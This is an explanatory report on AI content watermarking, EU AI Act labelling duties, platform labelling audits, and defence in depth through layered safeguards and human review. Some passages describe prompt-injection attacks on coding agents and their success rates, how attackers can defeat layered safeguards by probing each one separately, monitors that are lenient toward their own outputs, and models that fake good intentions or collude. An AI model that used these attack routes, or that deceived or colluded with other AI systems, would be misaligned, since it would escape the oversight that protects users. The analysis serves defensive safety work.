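Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of it. In its usual setting, SynthID-Text does not change the odds of the model choosing each token. A key supplies the random numbers used to choose between plausible tokens, and the detector checks whether the text fits those numbers.

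Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on two open models, with a 1% false alarm rate. It detected 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance, because code leaves the model few free choices. The test found no measurable loss of quality in prose, although many users had complained that watermarks would spoil Claude's writing. In code, the success rate fell by three percentage points for one model and did not fall for the other.

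These results may understate what the companies can detect, since Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector and could not examine the systems that Google and Anthropic run. Short texts will remain difficult in any case. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, those under 200 tokens or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Many emails and social media posts are shorter than that.

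A positive result also cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, but outsiders have to take that on trust because they could not tell if a company gave each customer a different key.

### Images, signed records and detectors

An image watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels, too slight to see, that matching software can recognise. Some tools add it to the finished picture, while others build it into the random noise from which the model generates the picture.

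Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file. Under the main standard, C2PA, the software that makes or edits a picture records where it came from, what changed and whether AI was involved, then signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can check the signature to see whether someone has tampered with the record. Some cameras sign their photographs this way too. A signed picture can still mislead, for example when a genuine photograph has a false caption.

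A signed record is hard to alter without detection but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record is therefore not evidence that a picture is real. A watermark stays in the pixels, but editing and reformatting can weaken it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that people can also forge such signals. Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by adding a false mark to it.

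Detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content. They work without help from the company that made the AI tool, but they rely on differences between human and machine work, which may be small. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Researchers have found that such detectors wrongly flag second-language writing more often than writing by native speakers, because a limited vocabulary makes text look predictable, as AI text often does.

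### Article 50 of the AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that this grace period did not apply to the duty to label deepfakes.

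Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can notice without special software. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "deepfake" broadly. A realistic picture of a person or event that never existed can count if it could plausibly have existed and might mislead people, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Satire and art also need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which could include many of those who post deepfakes on social media.

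Breaching the Act can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that the code calls for providers to combine signed records with watermarks because no single technique meets all of the Act's requirements. Providers that sign the code must also offer a free detector. For now, someone with a suspicious picture has to try each company's detector in turn. Under the code, providers have until February 2, 2027 to set up a way to direct people to the right one.

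The AI Act has a labelling gap on social networks, where most people encounter AI images. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that networks that only host other people's content generally do not count as deployers. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists labels as one possible measure but does not make them compulsory.

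China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover both AI providers and the platforms where people share content. They require visible labels and marks in a file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for those marks. In principle this closes the gap, but the audits described below did not test platforms inside China, so they cannot show whether the Chinese rules work better.

### When human review replaces the label

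Article 50 also requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, at least by checking the facts. Correcting spelling is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. If an editor approves an article and an AI system then rewrites part of it, the exemption no longer applies. Readers should be able to find out easily who is responsible for the publication.

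A hospital that used AI to write a public web page about methotrexate could leave out the label if a pharmacist had checked the page properly and the hospital took responsibility for it. The drafted replies in the patient portal need no label under this rule, even without review, because private correspondence is not published text.

The exemption is reasonable if the pharmacist catches the errors, but readers cannot tell how carefully anyone checked, and reviewers in experiments missed many planted errors. The exemption removes only the visible label. The provider still has to mark its output, so a detector might find a watermark in an article that has no label.

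### One image on its way to a reader

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic picture of a flooded hospital and posts it during a storm. A label identifying the picture as AI-made can disappear at any point in this process.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The tool generates the picture | The tool adds no mark |
| The person saves or edits it | A screenshot drops the signed record, or editing weakens the watermark |
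| The person uploads it | The platform's software strips the record |
| The platform checks for marks | It looks for a different kind of mark |
| The platform displays the post | It has read the mark but shows no label |
| Someone copies the picture to another site | The copy has lost its record and its label |
| A reader sees it | The reader overlooks or misunderstands the label |

Some of these failures happen when one company marks a picture as AI-made and another doesn't show users a label. Meta's AI tool added a standard note of AI origin to its pictures' metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those pictures as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC concludes that they were not reading the note. An Adobe executive who works on C2PA told Indicator, a news publication, that many platforms read signed records but sometimes use them only internally.

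According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Washington Post journalists posted one video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. The video had a signed record, but none of the platforms kept it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was AI-made.

### What the audits found

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate deepfake labels in 8%. The legal duty to mark and label content had not yet started, so companies that used these measures did so voluntarily.

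Other audits tested the platforms. Indicator posted AI images and videos in autumn 2025 and repeated the exercise in March 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded material from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and had experts look for deepfakes among existing posts.

| Audit | Material | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
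| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Test uploads with standard marks on four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts found on the same platforms | 33% |

The 33% and 61% figures come from different platforms and different material, so they do not show that labelling nearly doubled. Indicator's two audits are easier to compare, and every platform except Instagram did better in the second. The last row matters most for readers. Its deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and some probably came from tools that add no marks. Experts can count only the fakes they recognise, so the labelled share of all deepfakes could be different.

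If the 2025 figure for generators still held and people used all the generators equally, about 23% of AI images (0.38 × 0.61) would get a label. If every generator complied with Article 50, the share would rise to 61%. Platforms would have to label the remaining 39%, but the AI Act generally doesn't require them to label what their users post.

Labelling more aggressively would also put more false labels on human work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against a false label.

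### What labels do to readers

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged whether news posts with pictures were true. The researchers varied whether the claim was true and whether the picture was AI-made. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-made pictures, which is what lawmakers want. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

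An accurate report can use an AI-made illustration, and someone can lie about a flood using a real photograph of a different one. Yet people seem to have treated the label as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim was true, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was.

Labelling text as AI-made can change what readers think of it without changing its influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments were about as persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI, to a human expert or to no one. This is plausible because readers can weigh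 an argument without knowing who wrote it. A news photograph is different because much of its value as evidence depends on a camera having captured the scene.

Labelling only some deepfakes can also make viewers more likely to believe the rest. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled misleading AI content. Suppose a platform labels 33 of every 100 deepfakes, and half of viewers would believe each one if none were labelled. If a label cuts belief to 30%, labelling reduces belief overall only if belief in the other 67 rises by less than about ten percentage points.

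Creators also have a reason to avoid labels, because some studies find that people engage less with labelled posts. A platform could instead label posts that are misleading, however they were made. It would then have to judge whether each claim was true, which watermarks and signed records cannot show.

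## How much safety does a second or third layer add?

In defence in depth, an organisation puts several measures between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The measures can therefore compensate for one another's failures, unlike the steps in labelling. The military and the nuclear industry relied on defence in depth long before anyone applied it to AI.

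The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes are each measure's weaknesses. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and a hazard reaches the patient when the holes in every slice line up. At the hospital, a patient receives a wrong dose if the AI model writes it in a draft, the automatic check misses it and the physician approves the draft.

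The model shows why accidents can be rare even when no single safeguard is very good. How rare they are depends on how often the holes line up, and AI safeguards often have holes in the same places.

### From one in ten to one in ten billion

If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure rates. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of the techniques add no safety.

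Nobody could confirm the lower figure by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in ten billion trials, a tester would need to run about 30 billion without a failure. Butler and Finelli raised this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when failures are extremely rare, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

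Whether or not the layers are independent, the overall miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the cases that got past the first, and so on for each further layer. If the first layer misses 10% of harmful cases and each of the other nine misses half of what reaches it, about one harmful case in 5,000 gets through. This is a large improvement on one in ten, but it is about two million times the rate of one in ten billion for ten independent layers that each miss 10%.

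### A formula for two layers

For two layers, the chance that both miss a harmful case is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. To find φ, an organisation runs both layers on the same harmful cases, records each layer's misses as 1 and catches as 0, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. A φ of 1 means the layers miss exactly the same cases, 0 means their misses are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to miss different cases.

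The table shows the effect on two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases.

| φ | Harmful cases that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a φ of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of cases that get through. This correlation can arise even if neither layer influences the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this explanation to a model of software failure by Eckhardt and Lee.

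Suppose half of all wrong doses are obvious, and each layer misses 1% of them. The other half are subtle, and each layer misses 19%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers' misses are unrelated within each group, about 18 wrong doses in 1,000 get past both layers, compared with 10 if their misses were unrelated overall. This corresponds to a φ of 0.09.

### Adding a person to a classifier

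In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, both the testers and a classifier judged planted dangerous commands. Anthropic published enough counts to calculate how much their misses overlapped, but the calculation below is not Anthropic's.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

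The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both (0.110 × 0.864 × 1,053). The actual number was 110, so the correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.09.

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would therefore have cut missed commands from 116 to 110. The testers would have added so little mainly because they missed so many dangerous commands themselves. Even if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If they had blocked 60% of the dangerous commands, as people did in Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, and φ had stayed the same, the two layers together would have missed about 60.

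The testers, already a weak layer, were even weaker on the commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 cases were independent, though they might not be if many testers saw the same command. Perhaps the commands that the classifier allowed also looked more innocent to people. Because the two layers' miss rates were so far apart, φ could not have exceeded 0.14 even if the testers had missed everything the classifier missed, so 0.09 is a substantial overlap.

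The same table strongly supports adding the classifier where people already approve every command, since that would cut the misses from 910 to 110. But the study compared people and the classifier on the same commands without running them in sequence, and a person who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may read it differently.

Another test that Anthropic reports did measure a second layer in operation. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios, ten times each, using malicious instructions in outside content. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, the rate fell to 5.83%, a reduction of roughly 70%.

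About 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without an extra check, and none succeeded with one. This second layer had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is very weak evidence of how well it works. The comparison between companies may also be skewed, because a competitor paid for the test and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model.

### Programs written separately, with the same mistakes

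Software engineers encountered the problem of shared failures long before generative AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the answer most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs written by students at two universities, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million tests, six programs never failed and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

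The overlap occurred even between students at different universities. Some made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped them to correct. They concluded that using several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

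*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The study used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

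Changing the coding agent or the language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 121 (φ = 1). In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different coding agents.

Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three and took the majority's answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the original average. Voting could not correct an error that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

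A broader test gave a less encouraging result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

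In a layered system, any one safeguard can block an action, whereas in a vote a single dissenting check can be outvoted. Layering can therefore stop a harmful action that only one check catches, but a false alarm from any one check also blocks an acceptable action. Both arrangements fail when all the checks make the same mistake.

### Models that check models like themselves

Many AI systems now use one language model to check another. If the two models agree on an answer, it might be right, or both might have made the same mistake.

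*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Harder questions explained little of this trend. A better checker can still catch more errors overall, but the gain may be smaller than its miss rate alone suggests.

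*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) paired each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one of them. It also used probes to read two models' internal activity, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated between the models as the errors in their written answers. Probing a second model's internal activity therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

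*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The two tended to make the same errors, and passing cases from one to the other gained little. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people whose grades served as the right answers. The researchers could not separate that explanation from others, such as similar training or an overly literal reading of the criteria.

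A model may also be too lenient with its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models missed more dangerous or incorrect actions when the conversation presented them as the model's own previous turns. Only telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect. Developers can therefore easily avoid the problem by asking for the check in a new conversation, although the checker will still have the blind spots it acquired in training.

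### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The experiments on shared errors concern ordinary mistakes. Dung and Mai asked whether techniques for preventing a catastrophe would also fail together. They considered seven techniques for alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback rewards it for answers that another model prefers. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is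 a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
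| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| A model learns early to fake good intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Training on one bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
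| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion, so adding either to human feedback would not cover any of its weaknesses. These techniques are also among the cheapest to use with today's models. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, which is that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations.

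That makes debate and representation engineering a promising pair, but Dung and Mai know of no leading model that uses debate in its training, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Their text is also more pessimistic than their table in three places. In the text, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to faked intentions and collusion, and they count extreme abilities as a weakness of Scientist AI.

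All these entries are the two researchers' tentative judgements, not measurements, and no one can calculate φ from them. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability but fail at different points. The table also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and institutional controls, which might fail under different conditions.

### When two safeguards cover each other's gaps

O'Brien and colleagues found that two safeguards have different weaknesses. Data filtering holds up under fine-tuning, but a filtered model can still use a passage that contains the answer. Circuit breaking, the scrambling method that fine-tuning quickly undid, stopped models from using such passages.

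Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one of them. They did better, for example, when attackers first showed them several answered questions or directly manipulated their internal activity. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it a passage containing the answer. Fine-tuning probably weakened the circuit breaking, and the passage supplied the information that filtering had removed.

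Attackers can search for a way through several safeguards, whereas the holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model line up by chance. Suppose each of two safeguards stops all but one in 1,000 methods of attack, and their failures are unrelated. An attacker who tries methods at random and learns only whether the whole attack succeeded would need about a million attempts on average. If the attacker can test each safeguard separately and combine the methods that work, about 2,000 attempts would be enough. Organisations can make this harder by not revealing which safeguard blocked a request.

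A layer also has to be able to detect the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with assumed detection rates, and assumes that the layers are independent. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model alone lets through 40% of attacks, and filters on the request and the answer cut this to 6%. When the instruction is in a document that the system retrieves, the model alone lets through 80%. The request filter barely helps because it doesn't examine the document, and 42% of attacks succeed with both filters. Having a separate model with no permissions read the document reduces this to 4.2%.

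Under the same assumptions, the two filters wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Every additional filter can only raise that number, unless a second check has to confirm each block.

### Choosing a layer that fails differently

A weaker layer can be the better choice if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a hospital's first check misses 10% of wrong doses. If a second check also misses 10%, with a φ of 0.6, the two together would miss 64 of every 1,000 wrong doses. If the second check instead misses 30% but has a φ of 0, they would miss 30. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same cases as other techniques.

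Ghanem suggests looking at what two layers have in common, including their training data, underlying model, tools and method of checking. The company name is a poor guide to how much they share, since rival companies train on much of the same public material. The table applies this approach to the hospital's drafts.

| Second check on a dose | What it shares with the model that wrote the draft | Other weaknesses |
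|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Training, information and context | May go easy on its own work |
| The same model in a new conversation | Training and probably information | Has the same gaps in knowledge |
| Another company's model | Much of the training data | May make similar errors |
| Software that compares the dose with the prescription | The patient's record | Checks nothing except the dose |
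| A pharmacist who works out the dose before reading the draft | The patient's record, unless the pharmacist asks the patient | Gets tired and has limited time |

Fixed software rules are attractive because they lack a language model's tendencies. For some programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Neither method can establish whether the rule or specification is correct. If the prescription on file is wrong, the software will approve a draft that repeats the error, and so will a physician who relies on the same record. Asking the patient to read out the label on the bottle would provide information from another source.

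A human reviewer doesn't automatically add an independent check either. A pharmacist who reads the AI's answer first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before reading it.

The hospital can then measure the overlap. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. Suppose the checker misses 10% of the wrong doses that pharmacists plant, but 30% of those the model produces. The ratio is 3, so testing only with planted errors would underestimate how many of the model's errors get through by a factor of three. The hospital should repeat the measurement whenever the supplier updates either model, because an update can change which errors they share.

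## When does one measure strengthen or weaken another?

Adding a measure can change how well the others work, but calculations of the measures' combined effect treat each one's miss rate as fixed. For instance, a filter changes which cases a reviewer sees, and a reviewer's signature can release a company from a legal duty.

### Laws, logs and better classifiers

If an engineer is worried by test results and wants two more weeks of testing, a manager can easily overrule her. Doing so is riskier if skipping the tests would break the law. Legal duties can therefore give safety staff leverage inside a company, and California's protection for employees who report serious dangers adds to it. This argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than a comparison of companies with and without such duties.

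Laws also make records more useful. The AI Act's duty to keep logs supports the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules, because a company can't disclose logs it has deleted. The disclosure rules in turn let injured people use those logs as evidence. But liability can also make records worse, because staff who expect their emails to appear in court may stop writing down their doubts. The US aviation regulator reduces this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days.

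Records of failures can improve classifiers. Anthropic began scoring answers together with requests after its testers found harmful answers that looked innocent on their own. In draft guidance in June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for financial regulation, similarly advised banks to track when staff override an AI system's recommendations and use the pattern to refine the system.

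Training a classifier on reviewers' decisions works only if those decisions are good. If a company used decisions like those of Anthropic's testers, 86% of the dangerous commands in its training data would be labelled safe. Reviewers may also be using AI to make their decisions. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

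### Which cases reach the reviewer

A classifier cuts the number of cases people must judge, but it also changes how often they see a real problem, which affects how well they search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

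The hospital's dose check could therefore help or hinder the physician. It flags 64 drafts in 1,000, and a pharmacist who reads only those finds an error in nearly one in four. A physician who reads only the other 936 finds an error in about one in 190, compared with one in 50 before the hospital installed the check. If rarity affects doctors as it affected the volunteers, the physician will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Airports have the same problem and insert images of fake weapons among real scans to keep screeners alert. A hospital could plant errors in drafts too, provided it made sure none reached a patient.

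### Relaxing because something else is checking

People may also search less carefully because they trust an earlier check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this in *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023) by having 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

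Both groups inspected almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The people who worked after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, so telling them to inspect the whole board would probably not have helped.

On these five defects, the miss rate rose from 16% to 34%, but the robot could still be worth having. If it missed one defect in ten, and people never overlooked a defect it had marked, the two together would miss 3.4% of all defects. That is about twice the 1.6% we would expect if people missed unmarked defects as rarely as they do when working alone, but still far below 16%. The robot would make inspection worse only if it missed more than about 47% of the defects.

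The evidence for AI agents is more limited. People in Yan's experiment blocked slightly fewer overreaching actions when a model had already approved the routine ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### A signature that avoids a rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

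A rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by software gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. A lender that has an employee approve every automated refusal can argue that the rule doesn't apply. The customer may then have less protection than if the lender had admitted that software made the decision. There is a similar incentive when AI-written text is exempt from labelling after human review.

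Courts have limited this tactic. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and applied the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a loan. Otherwise the scoring company could say that the lender decided, while the lender had little information about how the company had calculated the score.

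These rulings make a token reviewer less useful to a company, but a customer has to suspect that the review was a formality and find evidence. Approval records would help. If they showed that an officer had approved 400 refusals in an hour and changed none, the bank would struggle to argue that the review was meaningful.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure and so protects the system and its maker, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had no direct indication of the valve's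 position.

In a newer, less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She could perhaps have prevented the death, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

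Blaming the reviewer weakens other measures because it gives the company less reason to repair the system. In the deterrence model, it lowers both the company's expected penalty and its loss of reputation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures of human review are often outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility in ways that avoid "scapegoating". The Product Liability Directive already does part of this, because a physician's oversight does not reduce the software company's liability.

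### When each side relies on the other

A provider may leave a check to the deployer because the deployer knows its own customers, while the deployer assumes that the provider tested the product. Both may have sensible reasons, but neither does the check. Instructions that tell users to verify every output make this more likely, because the provider can then rely on a check it cannot confirm.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how several checks can depend on a single result. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software, which is not generative AI, matched his old driving licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video. The document reporting the match carried a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed six photographs, including the one of Williams, to a woman who had seen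 only the video, and she picked him. Her choice depended on the same poor image and on a photograph the software had selected, so it did not independently confirm the match. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. A rule requiring independent evidence now backs up the software's warning.

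The FSB recommends that banks ask, before buying an AI system, whether its design allows effective oversight and how much oversight the provider supplies, including when it updates the model. It notes that providers' published documents may describe a model's abilities without explaining how to integrate it safely. The bank remains accountable in any case, so it has a reason to ask. A written list of checks, with one party named beside each, would at least show which checks nobody had taken on.

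### Green's case against relying on oversight

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Green (2021; journal version 2022) argues against this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He sorted the 41 policies he reviewed into three types: those that restrict decisions made solely by software, those that require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and those that require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

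All three types rely on people to recognise and correct bad advice. Green disputes that people can do this reliably, even under policies that require meaningful oversight. He argues that the policies also make flawed software easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the official who has the final word. When the software fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that official, as happened after Williams's arrest.

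Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, before buying software to help decide welfare claims, a city would have to test whether its caseworkers caught planted errors. If they missed most of them, the city could redesign the review or drop the plan.

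The first half of Green's argument has strong support, including the newer experiments with coding agents and physicians. His claim that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt worse software is harder to establish, because that requires knowing what the agencies would have done otherwise. His remedy could also fail in the way he describes, since a council committee with a 300-page justification and an hour to discuss it might approve whatever it received. Still, a committee decides on a system once, so it can spend longer on the evidence than a caseworker can on each claim.

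### Other reasons to involve a person

Catching errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles, which can overlap. The examples in the table are new.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A physician fixes a wrong dose, adapts advice to an unusual patient or notices bias |
| Resilience | Staff take over when the system breaks down |
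| Justificatory | A loan officer gives an applicant reasons for a refusal |
| Dignitary | A doctor, and not a chatbot, tells a patient that she has cancer |
| Accountability | A named editor answers for an article |
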